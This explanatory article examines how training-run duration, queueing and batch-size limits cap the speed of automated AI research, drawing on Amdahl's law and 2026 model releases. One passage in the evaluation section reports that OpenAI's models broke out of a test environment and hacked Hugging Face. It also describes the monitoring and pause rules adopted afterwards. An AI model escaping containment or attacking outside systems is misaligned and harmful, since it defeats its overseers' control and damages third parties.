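# Training-run duration and serial experiment latency as limits on the speed of automated AI research

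## What is the serial-time limit on AI research?

The serial-time limit on AI research is the maximum pace of research set by how long experiments take, regardless of how many researchers take part. AI is mostly an experimental field. Researchers change how they build a model, train a model with the change, test it, and use the result to decide what to try next. Training and testing both take time to run on computers.

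The limit has become a practical question because AI systems now do part of this work. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre. They write that leading AI companies already use their own best models to help build better ones, and that OpenAI has announced the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Under full automation, when AI systems can do all the research work of a company's staff, a company could have vastly more researchers than it has today, but it is less clear that it would make progress vastly faster.

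Suppose a company replaces its research staff with a million automated researchers, AI agents that propose, run and interpret experiments. One of them suggests a change to the training method, and the only convincing test is to train a mid-sized model with the change, which takes three weeks on the company's machines. A human team might have spent another three weeks discussing the idea, writing the code and interpreting the results. The automated researchers might do all that in an afternoon, but the test still takes three weeks. If each idea depends on the result of the previous test, the company gets through about seventeen such steps in a year, compared with eight or nine for the human team.

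### One research cycle

A language model is a long list of numbers (its parameters) and a program that uses them to turn input text into an output. A training run sets those numbers. The computer takes a batch of examples, measures how badly the model does on them, shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each step starts from the numbers the previous step produced. Most of the computing goes into pretraining on a huge body of text, and shorter runs afterwards adapt the model to what its users want.

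An evaluation tests a trained model on questions or tasks and scores its answers. It can be slow, partly because of steps other than generating the answers. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of six months of computing jobs at the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2023, breaks down the time taken by one evaluation in which a model writes short programs. Writing the programs took only about half of the time. Loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5%, and checking whether the programs worked took another 19%. The expensive chips were idle during these other steps.

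A research cycle is one round of choosing an experiment, coding it, running it, evaluating it and deciding what to do next. The relevant measure of its length is wall-clock time, the time that elapses however many machines are working. Thinking and coding take up some of that time. The job then waits in a queue until enough chips are free, and then it runs. After evaluation, somebody has to record the result in a form that the next decision can use, which includes noticing if a bug has made it worthless. Toner and colleagues relay a different division of the work, into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating and studying other people's work. This list covers what researchers do, so it omits the queue, which can be a large part of the delay.

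Short experiment cycles already run without people. Fortune (2026) describes autoresearch, a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a single agent keeps improving one piece of code along a single path. According to the blogger turab45 in *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent edits the training code, trains a small model for exactly five minutes, computes a score, and keeps the edit if the score has improved or reverts it otherwise. That makes about 12 experiments an hour if the agent's own thinking time is close to zero.

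*VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren et al., 2026) gave agents a longer version of the same loop. Each agent had eight chips and 16 or 24 hours to improve a small model by changing its training data or method and, in some tasks, the software around it. After each attempt, the agent could submit the result for validation, read the score and a record of what the model had done, and revise. On one set of software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra raised the small model's success rate from 32.9% to 53.7%.

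### Too few chips or too little time

People who say that experiments hold AI research back can mean two rather different things.

People who say that experiments limit the speed of AI research may mean throughput, the number of experiments finished per unit of time. A shortage of compute (computing power) limits throughput, and more chips relieve it. Or they may mean latency, the time from submitting an experiment to having its result, including time in the queue. Latency limits how soon one result can inform the next experiment. How much it slows research depends on serial depth, the number of steps that must run in sequence because each needs the previous result.

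*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to illustrate the difference between parallel and serial work, though its subject is computation in general, not the organisation of research. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

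Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips and each test occupies 100 of them for one day, so it can run ten tests at once. A team with 60 independent ideas to test needs six days. It would need three days with 2,000 chips and one day with 6,000, so its speed is limited by the number of chips. Another team has only six tests, but each depends on the result of the previous one. This team also needs six days, even though it uses only a tenth of the chips. More chips would help it only if it could spread each test over more of them and so finish each test sooner.

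That last condition is why more chips relieve latency in part. They can shorten a single run as long as the work inside the run divides well. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gives the arithmetic for an extreme case. Five years of training on 50,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) is the same amount of computing as a tenth of a year on 2.5 million of them. A company can swap the long run for the short one only if the training still works when it is fifty times as wide. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, draws the line more sharply. In his account more compute adds streams of experiments, and only better technology, such as faster chips, compresses a single stream. (He treats the difficulty of coordinating a million researchers as a separate bottleneck.)

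In practice the two limits are hard to tell apart, because a queue turns a shortage of chips into delay. In the team with 60 ideas, ten tests finish on the first day and the last ten on the sixth. Each test runs for one day, but the average wait for a result is three and a half days. If the team with the chain of six tests shares the machine, and each of its tests spends two days in the queue, its six days become eighteen. To the team, the experiments seem slow. More chips would cut the eighteen days to six, but no further.

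The Shanghai records show a queue of this kind. On one of the laboratory's two clusters, evaluations made up 92.9% of all jobs but used only 0.8% of the chip time. They were the shortest and smallest jobs, yet they waited longest, because the operators had reserved most of the chips for pretraining and let evaluations share the rest. Half of all jobs ran for two minutes or less, so even a short wait could make up most of the latency. The waits were partly the result of a decision about priorities, which a company can reverse without buying anything. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports a similarly lopsided mix on a Japanese cluster of 800 chips, with many small jobs and a few large ones that took most of the chip time. Only one project used that cluster, so competition between unrelated users does not explain the pattern.

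A million automated researchers could lengthen the queue for compute, since they would think of far more experiments than the available chips could run. They could also shorten it by discarding weak ideas before running them. The net effect depends on how good their judgement is, which is hard to infer from how many of them there are.

Even specialists conflate limits on serial time with limits on compute. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each member of staff, each copy thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Most of the five named the runtime of experiments as the main constraint. Runtime is a matter of time, but the paper discusses it under a heading about compute, and one of the five attributed the constraint to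 a backlog of jobs waiting to run, which more chips would clear. Readers of such interviews can distinguish the two limits by asking whether a laboratory with unlimited chips would still have the problem.

### Amdahl's law

An argument about computer design shows how much waiting slows research overall. Amdahl (1967) argued that connecting many processors would give disappointing speedups, because about 40% of the instructions in real programs were housekeeping that had to run in sequence. A specialised machine might halve the housekeeping but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. Halving it leaves 20 of every 100 instructions, which limits the speedup to five times however many processors run the rest. Cutting it to a third leaves about 13, which limits the speedup to roughly seven times.

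His paper has no equations, but the argument fits in one line. Let a research cycle take one unit of time. A share w of it cannot go faster, and the rest becomes k times faster. The new cycle then lasts w + (1 − w)/k, and the gain is the old length divided by the new:

speedup = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

In the company with the three-week test, the human cycle lasted six weeks and the test took half of it, so w = 0.5. If AI does everything else 30 times faster, the other three weeks shrink to 17 hours and the whole cycle takes just under 22 days, which is 1.9 times faster. With k = 1,000 the cycle is 1.998 times faster, and no value of k makes it more than twice as fast. HPCwire's column *Compilers and More* (2015) gives the same limit for a program that is half sequential, regardless of how many processors work on the other half.

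| Share that cannot speed up (w) | Rest 30 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster | Ceiling (1/w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 23 | 91 | 100 |

Faster thinking hardly speeds up research when w, the share of research time spent waiting for experiments to run, is large. When w is small, the maximum speedup depends heavily on its exact value, rising from 20 times at 5% to 100 times at 1%. The value of w also varies across AI research. Forethought's interviewees said that coding time usually holds up small experiments more than running time does, so automation should speed those up much more than large ones.

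The share has to be measured from the cycle before the speed-up. Once AI does the rest of the work 30 times faster, the test in the example fills 97% of the new cycle. The law therefore predicts that an automated researcher will spend nearly all its time waiting even where automation has doubled the pace, so a high measured waiting share does not by itself show that automation has had little effect.

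Writers on AI also apply the law to a different obstacle, the tasks that AI cannot do. Toner and colleagues describe a version in which AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but people still have to invent research programmes or operate data centres, and their work limits the speed of research. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman applies the law to science as a whole. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by about 5%. Much of the remaining 95% in his example is hiring, visas and peer review. Full automation would remove the human delays from AI research but not the training runs, so the serial-time argument still applies to a company whose AI can do everything its staff could.

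The law rests on two assumptions, and the main replies to the argument attack one or the other.

One assumption is that the wait, w, is fixed. Amdahl was optimistic about speeding up sequential computers because engineers had overcome each earlier bottleneck. There is some similar evidence in AI. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, analysed a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible (METR, 2026). Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold reduction. The same reduction would shorten a three-week test to about 16 hours, but it may well not carry over, since the contestants worked on one small model with an unchanging target.

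The other assumption is that the researchers keep doing the same work. The formula counts cycles per year but doesn't measure how much researchers learn from each one. Forethought's interviewees thought that AI might end failing experiments early, catch subtle bugs and make every experiment as informative as today's best, though they disagreed about how much this would help. If it helps a lot, the company needs fewer cycles for the same progress.

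*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) makes the classic case against assuming that the amount of work stays fixed as processors are added. At Sandia National Laboratories, Gustafson had three simulations in which 0.4% to 0.8% of the work was serial. Amdahl's formula allows speedups of roughly 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors, but he measured 1,016 to 1,021. He explained that people with a bigger machine run a bigger problem that takes about as long as the old one did, and that the serial part barely grows. His speedup compares the time the bigger problem took with the time one processor would have needed for it.

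AI companies can likewise use extra chips to train a larger model, or many variants at once, in the same three weeks, so they learn more from each wait. But the habit Gustafson described, of holding the run time constant, also makes it less likely that the speedup in the METR figures will shorten the wait. A company that learns to train its test model 31 times faster may well choose a larger test model that again takes three weeks.

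## How long does it take to train and evaluate a frontier model?

Based on developers' 2026 disclosures, a frontier model takes roughly three months or more to go from the start of pretraining to general release. Pretraining probably takes about two of those months, and further training and testing take the rest. Measured durations exist mostly for small and mid-sized models. For the largest ones, outsiders have to rely on executives' remarks or compare announcement dates.

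### Small-scale tests

Companies test changes on small models before committing their machines to a large training run. The quickest tests take minutes, like the five-minute runs in Karpathy's autoresearch. Tests on models with a billion or more parameters take hours or days.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which studied the effect of adding written reflections to a model's training text, gives unusually full figures for its training runs. A model with 1.7 billion parameters took 9.9 hours to train on 80 chips, and one with 3 billion took 40 hours on 160 chips. The larger model's run had 254,313 sequential steps of about 0.56 seconds each. With twice the chips, each step was slightly faster than in the smaller run, but the larger run had five times as many steps because it used five times as much text.

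Researchers with less hardware per run wait longer. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026), a baseline model with 1.3 billion parameters took about five days to train on a single machine with eight chips. The project pretrained more than 100 models and used about 100,000 chip-hours, which would take one such machine 17 months. The researchers must therefore have trained many models at once, but they still waited five days or more for each result from a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

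### Pretraining

The best figure for a very large model is second-hand. In April 2026, the blogger alby13 (2026) reported that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said pretraining a 10-trillion-parameter model takes about two months. His figure was a round number for a run still under way. The model also shared its data centre with six others in training, so training it alone might take less time.

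The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a measured pretraining time of 21.9 days, and *EngGPT2* (2026) gives one of about 23 days on up to 512 chips of an older type. Musk's two months is not much longer, considering how much larger his model is. Developers generally train bigger models on more chips, so training time grows more slowly than the amount of computing required.

Part of a training run's wall-clock time does not contribute to the final model. *Beam Model Technical Report* uses "goodput" to mean the share of time spent on steps retained in the final model. Goodput was 77% over the whole run, so about five of the 21.9 days were lost. The operators used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days, and interruptions such as crashes accounted for much of the remainder. After some fixes, goodput rose to 92.3% over the last fifth of the steps, which took 3.4 days. At that pace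 the whole run would have lasted 17 days. Better engineering, by people or AI, can recover the five lost days, but the other 17 depend on how fast the machines can run the steps.

Training time also depends on the connections between machines. *Agora* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, on computers that members of the public could contribute. The run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and processed 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The 3-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* processed the same number in 40 hours. The *Agora* model was less than three times as large, but its training took 24 times as long.

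### Post-training

Further training stages start from the pretrained model. Developers often continue training it on more specialised or longer texts, a stage called mid-training. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The stages after pretraining can take a large share of the training time even when they use little computing. The EngGPT2 developers spent 20 hours training on long texts, seven days on mid-training and around ten days on post-training. These three stages used about 7% of the project's chip-hours but, if they ran back to back, more than 40% of its training time, because the developers used far fewer chips for most of this work than for pretraining. The two mid-training stages in *Beam Model Technical Report*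 were quicker, at 69 and 24.8 hours.

Reinforcement learning adds a delay because the model has to finish its attempts before they can be scored. In the small-scale work behind *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning was the most expensive stage because the model wrote several answers to each prompt at every training step. Writing answers also uses chips inefficiently. In its model of training costs, the research group Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pretraining.

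Most published figures for frontier models are plans. Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026) reports that Musk said in May 2026 that a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters had finished training. He said fine-tuning on examples had begun, reinforcement learning would start within days, and the model would be released in two to three weeks. That schedule left less than three weeks for reinforcement learning and final testing combined. Companies that put more effort into reinforcement learning probably need longer, but how much longer is hard to tell from outside.

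### Evaluation and safety testing

A test made up of fixed questions can be very fast. *Safety Mid-Training* reports 10 to 30 seconds for a small model to answer one set of questions on four chips. Bigger models and longer answers take more time, but the questions don't depend on one another, so a company can spread them over more chips.

Tests of agents are much slower. An agent works through a task in steps, and each step depends on the result of the previous one. Extra chips let the company test the agent on more tasks at once, but the full results arrive only when the longest task is finished. A company that put a new model through the day-long tests of Peng and colleagues, for example, would wait up to a day for the scores. If the test exposed a fault that took a day to correct, then testing, correcting and retesting the model would take up to three days.

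How long an evaluation takes depends on the agent's own working time, which can be much shorter than the time a person would need. A task that takes a programmer a day may take an agent an hour. The delay is still likely to grow as agents improve, because testing whether a model can carry out a project that keeps it busy for a week requires letting it work for a week. Shorter tasks may predict the result, but they leave out mistakes that build up only over long stretches of work.

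Evidence on how long safety testing takes is mostly indirect. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September 2026. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that access would start with a very limited group of testers working on cyber defence. General access followed 13 days later. The wait was longer for an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which missed its planned June launch. *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (9to5Google, 2026) reported that partners were still testing it in late July. Both intervals may include time Google spent improving the models or preparing the computers to run them, as well as safety testing.

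Safety work can also stop training. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns, according to Forlini (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

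OpenAI's new rules add further delays to the process. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If the evidence for that documentation comes from long agent tests, the time those tests take becomes part of the training time.

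### Release dates in 2026

Google's announcements allow a rough check on these figures. On 22 July 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that Google had started its most ambitious pretraining run yet, for Gemini 4 (Pichai 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Ten weeks later, on 30 September, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu announced the first Gemini 4 model (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). He opened it to developers, businesses and consumers in a second post on 13 October.

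Argon presumably came from the run Pichai described. If so, pretraining, post-training and the first tests together took ten weeks plus however long the run had been under way by 22 July, and general access came at least twelve weeks after the run began. These dates fit a pretraining run of around two months, but also a shorter run followed by more post-training, or a longer one that started well before the announcement.

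Three more models followed. 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026), a news report from Taiwan, dates Gemini 4 Carbon to 28 October and Gemini 4 Hydrogen to the middle of November. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the fourth model on 18 November. The four models were about 16 days apart on average.

A company can release models more often than it could by training them one at a time, because it can work on several at once, as xAI did with its seven. Google's 16-day interval between releases therefore doesn't show that it can train a frontier model in 16 days. Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026) describes the overlap at xAI in July, when the model that finished training in May was powering Grok 4.5 and a larger one was nearing the end of its first training run. If a company starts a new model every two weeks and each takes three months, it will eventually release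 one every two weeks. This overlap increases throughput without reducing latency, which is still three months per model. Several releases can also share one pretraining run and differ only in their later training.

Release dates also depend on commercial decisions. Google planned to release new models monthly, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger base models*, though Gemini 3.5 Pro apparently fell outside that schedule. A company can hold back a finished model or announce one that few people can use yet. Epoch AI's cost model allows for a lag of several months between when companies use research compute for a model and when they release it.

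Kavukcuoglu has a different explanation for Google's pace. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview in which he called using AI to help build its successors a major factor in the company's recent progress. He may well be right, since AI could have sped up coding, debugging or the choice of training methods, any of which would bring releases forward without shortening any training run.

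### A trend towards longer runs

Frontier training runs had been getting longer for years. Epoch AI analysed 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. It used a log-linear fit and found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), doubling roughly every two years. Longer runs had accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and more and better chips accounted for the rest.

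Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer once they reach about nine months, because extending them further would no longer be worthwhile. Its median estimate for when this will happen is May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Training compute could then grow more slowly, unless companies made up the difference by adding chips faster.

The few examples from 2026 don't fit the trend well. If typical runs grow 1.4 times longer each year and reach nearly nine months in May 2027, they should have lasted about six months in May 2026. Musk gave a figure of two months for a 10-trillion-parameter model, and unless Google had started long before Pichai spoke, pretraining for Gemini 4 also took much less than six months. Two companies are weak evidence against a trend fitted to 38 models, and Epoch AI could include only models for which it had an estimate of training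 time. Even so, runs may well have stopped getting longer before reaching the predicted limit. Companies have been building large clusters quickly, and a company with many more chips can train a larger model without a longer run.

### The longest run worth starting

The nine-month limit comes from an argument in *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) about when a developer should start training to have the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting later leaves less time for the run but lets the developer use better chips and algorithms, because the simplest version of the argument assumes that neither can be changed once training begins.

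Let the run last L years, and let the combined quality of chips and algorithms grow at a rate of g per year. A run that starts L years before the deadline uses tools that are worse by a factor of exp(−gL) than those available at the deadline. The amount of useful training per dollar is then proportional to

V(L) = L × exp(−gL)

The slope of L × exp(−gL), where L is the length of the run and g is the combined rate at which chips and algorithms improve, is (1 − gL) × exp(−gL), which is zero when L = 1/g. Lengthening a run helps up to that point, after which the loss from using older chips and algorithms outweighs the gain from extra training time. During a run of the best length, chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of about 2.7.

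Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35. The natural logarithms of these factors, 1.10 and 0.30, sum to g = 1.40 per year. One divided by g is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in the inputs gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Faster software progress would make long runs much less attractive. If AI researchers improved algorithms ten times as fast in logarithmic terms, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks, g would be 11.3, and the best run would last about one month. The table applies the formula to both cases and shows each run's value as a percentage of the best possible at that rate of progress.

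| Length of run | Value at current rates | Value with software progress ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% | 100% |
| 2 months | 50% | 78% |
| 4 months | 80% | 24% |
| 8.6 months | 100% | 0.7% |
| 12 months | 94% | less than 0.1% |

At current rates the curve is fairly flat near its peak. A company that trains for four months instead of 8.6 gives up only a fifth of the value, and it may accept that loss to release a model before its competitors. Long runs are therefore partly an economic choice. A developer that trains for several months might have been able to train the same model in less time on more chips, and it might choose a different run length if algorithms began to improve much faster.

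The best length for a training run depends heavily on what the developer can change during the run. Sevilla and colleagues first considered only improvements in hardware and got about 3.6 years. Including software progress, at a slower rate than Epoch AI now assumes, reduced this to 1.2 years. If budgets also rise and the developer has to buy all the chips at the start, waiting becomes more attractive and the limit falls to 6.5 months. If the developer can instead spend new money on extra chips during the run, a case added in May 2026, the limit is 10.2 months. Epoch AI leaves rising budgets out of its main estimate because it thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add chips partway through a run.

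The argument fails if a developer can rent any number of chips for any period, because the developer would then wait until just before the deadline and train very briefly on an enormous number of them. Sevilla and colleagues accept this for runs that need only a small share of the available chips, but the largest runs need too many to rent this way. They also think their figures are probably too high, because uncertainty about future progress discourages long commitments and equipment breaks down.

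The main published objection is that developers don't choose the length of their runs this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, which came out of a 2023 mentorship programme involving Epoch AI and Harvard students, compared the theory with records of 95 training runs. New chips come out every one to two years, so most developers wouldn't get better hardware by delaying a run by a few months. They can also reuse their chips, which makes it less wasteful to buy them for a short run. The chips were on average 2.5 years old at the time of training, and developers who started later or ran for less time didn't consistently use better ones. Researchers associated with EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, said they gave little thought to delaying a run for better hardware.

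Sevilla and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that developers need not calculate the best run length, because those who stray far from it will lose to competitors with better models. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because a company loses little by training for half the best time. But the objection mostly concerns the theory's account of how developers decide. The longest run in the records, from 2019, lasted six months, which is within all but the strictest of the theory's limits, and the post calls those limits plausible. The limits are more useful as a ceiling on sensible run lengths than as a forecast of actual ones.

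A company has reason to cut its training runs to one month only once algorithms are already improving ten times as fast, so the one-month figure doesn't explain how automated research would reach that speed. A one-month run also does less than an eighth as much computing as an 8.6-month run on the same chips. The company could make up the difference by buying more chips, but only to the extent that the work within a run can be split among them.

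## Why can't more or faster chips make a training run as short as one likes?

The length of a training run is the number of steps multiplied by the time each step takes. More chips can reduce both, up to a point, and faster chips reduce the time per step. But a run still has a minimum length, because each step needs the parameters that the previous step produced, and some calculations within a step also have to happen in order. Pretraining now takes companies weeks, which is far longer than its minimum, while reinforcement learning on long tasks is much closer to its own.

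### Larger batches and fewer steps

The simplest way to use more chips is to give each group of them its own copy of the model and its own share of the batch. Each copy calculates a gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce the error on its share. The copies then average their gradients and all make the same change. With twice as many chips, the model can process twice as many examples per step in about the same time, but the run gets shorter only if the larger batch reduces the number of steps needed.

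More chips shorten a run at first because they allow a larger batch to be processed at each step. A gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate, like a poll of 20 voters, and some of the resulting steps cancel one another out. A larger batch reduces the noise, so the model can safely take bigger steps and needs fewer of them. Once the estimate is nearly exact, further examples add little. Even an exact gradient only describes how the loss changes near the current parameters, so the model still has to take many steps.

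McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put this trade-off into a formula. Let S be the number of steps a model needs to reach a given level of performance, E the number of examples it processes on the way, and B the batch size. S_min is the fewest steps possible, with enormous batches, and E_min is the fewest examples possible, with tiny ones. Then

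S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

E = E_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

where B_crit, the critical batch size, equals E_min / S_min.

| Batch size | Steps, compared with the minimum | Data, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 times | 1.1 times |
| Half of critical | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| Critical | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 times critical | 1.33 times | 4 times |
| 10 times critical | 1.1 times | 11 times |

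Well below the critical batch size, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps and requires little extra data. Training at the critical size takes twice the minimum number of steps, so enlarging the batch further could at most halve the number, even with unlimited chips. A batch ten times the critical size would cut the steps by 45% but require 5.5 times as much data.

McCandlish and his co-authors admitted that their derivation relied on unfounded assumptions. They tested it on eight tasks, including image recognition and the video game Dota 2, and found that a simple measure of gradient noise predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. The largest useful batch ranged from tens of thousands of images to millions of moments of play in Dota 2.

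More recent work has found a fault in the formula. It implies that a batch of one example makes the best use of data, but as Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens*, points out, language models trained with the common AdamW method do best with much larger batches. (AdamW is an optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into parameter changes.) Schaipp instead models the loss, a measure of the model's error, as

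loss = E + A / N^α + B / M^β + C / K^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, M the number of tokens per batch and K the number of steps. The other letters are constants fitted to data, and E and B don't mean what they did above. A huge batch makes the third term vanish, but the last term shrinks only with more steps. This formula therefore also has a minimum number of steps for any given loss, though it lacks the earlier formula's factor of two.

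### How the critical batch size grows

The critical batch size appears to grow more slowly than the amount of training data, so companies that train on more data also have to take more steps. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law that Zhang and colleagues measured, in which the critical batch size is proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.47. Under that law, ten times as much data allows batches about three times as large, so training takes 3.4 times as many steps.

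Schaipp used 246 training results to estimate the best batch size, which is slightly different from the critical batch size, and found that it grows with the amount of data raised to the power 0.566. By that estimate, ten times the data requires about 2.7 times as many steps. The best batch size in his formula hardly depends on the size of the model, which is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found for the critical batch size. A company that trains a model of the same size on much more text should therefore expect to need more steps, even if it has plenty of chips.

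The critical batch size also rises during a run, according to both McCandlish and his co-authors and *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025). A developer can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them later. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its V4-Pro model, raising the batch size to at most 94.4 million tokens. The model trained on 33 trillion tokens, so it needed at least 350,000 steps.

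It is less clear how much such schedules save. Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, calculated the best batch size at each point in a run and reported that it improved computing efficiency by 6% to 15% in tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The best schedule depends on how the developer reduces the learning rate, which controls the size of the parameter changes. Under their theory, a constant batch size is best if the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero. The theory also assumes that gradient noise stays constant over the run, which *Critical Batch Size Revisited* contradicts, so the calculated schedules may not be the best ones.

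Changing the optimizer may help more. Developers have recently used Muon, which allows larger batches than AdamW before efficiency falls. A company with enough chips can therefore take fewer training steps, though it must still take them in sequence.

### The floor under each step

Chips can also divide the work inside a step. A language model has dozens of layers, and each takes the previous layer's output as its input. During training, the computer runs the text through the layers in order and then works backwards through them to calculate the gradient. Several chips can share the arithmetic of one layer, or different chips can hold different layers. But the chip that holds the tenth layer can't start on a piece of text until the ninth layer has finished with it.

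Developers keep such chips busy by cutting the batch into pieces and passing them along like cars on an assembly line. With eight groups of chips and eight pieces, a simple version of this method leaves each group idle 47% of the time, because the line has to fill up and then empty. With 64 pieces, the idle time falls to about 10%. Newer schedules can fill almost all the gaps with work that can be done later.

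If the work is cut into pieces that are too small, each chip spends most of its time waiting for data, because chips calculate much faster than they fetch data. Nvidia's H100, for example, can do about 300 multiplications, each with an addition, in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024, *Data movement limits to frontier model training*). The chips must also exchange results over slower links, and at the end of every step all copies of the model must combine their gradients. The next step can't begin until the slowest part of the cluster has finished.

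Erdil and Schneider-Joseph distinguish between delays caused by limited bandwidth and delays caused by latency. When the links between chips can't carry enough data per second, adding chips still speeds up training, but less than proportionally. In their model, doubling the number of chips then makes training roughly 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast. Latency is the time that even a tiny calculation or message takes to complete, and adding chips doesn't reduce it.

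They measured about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) for the smallest matrix multiplications, the main operation in a language model, on an older Nvidia chip. Allowing for communication as well, they assumed nine microseconds per multiplication. Their simplified model needs four such multiplications in sequence for each layer, two on the way forward and two on the way back. A model with 100 layers therefore needs at least

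4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

per step, even with unlimited chips. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* describes this latency wall as a sort of speed limit.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used the limit to estimate the largest model a company could train in three months. They measured runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations. With 2024 hardware, they expected chips to become noticeably less efficient in runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP and found runs above about 2 × 10^31 FLOP impossible. They stressed that these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

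A limit exists, but its size is very uncertain because the estimates depend heavily on batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simple calculation assumed 4 million tokens per batch, while DeepSeek's later batches were over 20 times larger. If batches that large remain efficient, the largest possible run grows by the square of that increase, or several hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had already considered a similar case. When they assumed that critical batch sizes grew as fast as an earlier DeepSeek study suggested, the point at which efficiency declined moved from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

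### How short could a real pretraining run be?

The US company Arcee AI has published enough about its open model Trinity Large for a rough calculation. The model has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for any one token, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Pretraining took 33 days, Arcee's Lucas Atkins said in VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*.

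The batch held 12,288 passages of 8,192 tokens each, or about 101 million tokens, for the first 4.9 trillion tokens. It then grew to 16,384 passages, or about 134 million tokens. This makes

4.9 trillion / 101 million + 12.1 trillion / 134 million ≈ 139,000 steps

Thirty-three days is 2.85 million seconds, so each step took an average of about 20.5 seconds, or a little less if the 33 days include interruptions.

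In the later part of the run, each chip processed an average of eight passages per step. With eight times as many chips, each would process one passage, and the run would take about four days if communication between chips added no time. To finish in one day, Arcee would need about 68,000 chips even if the work divided perfectly. It would need between about 217,000 and 388,000 if limited links between chips reduced the benefit of adding more from the start, as in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model.

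| Way of training Trinity Large | Chips | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 2,048 | 33 days |
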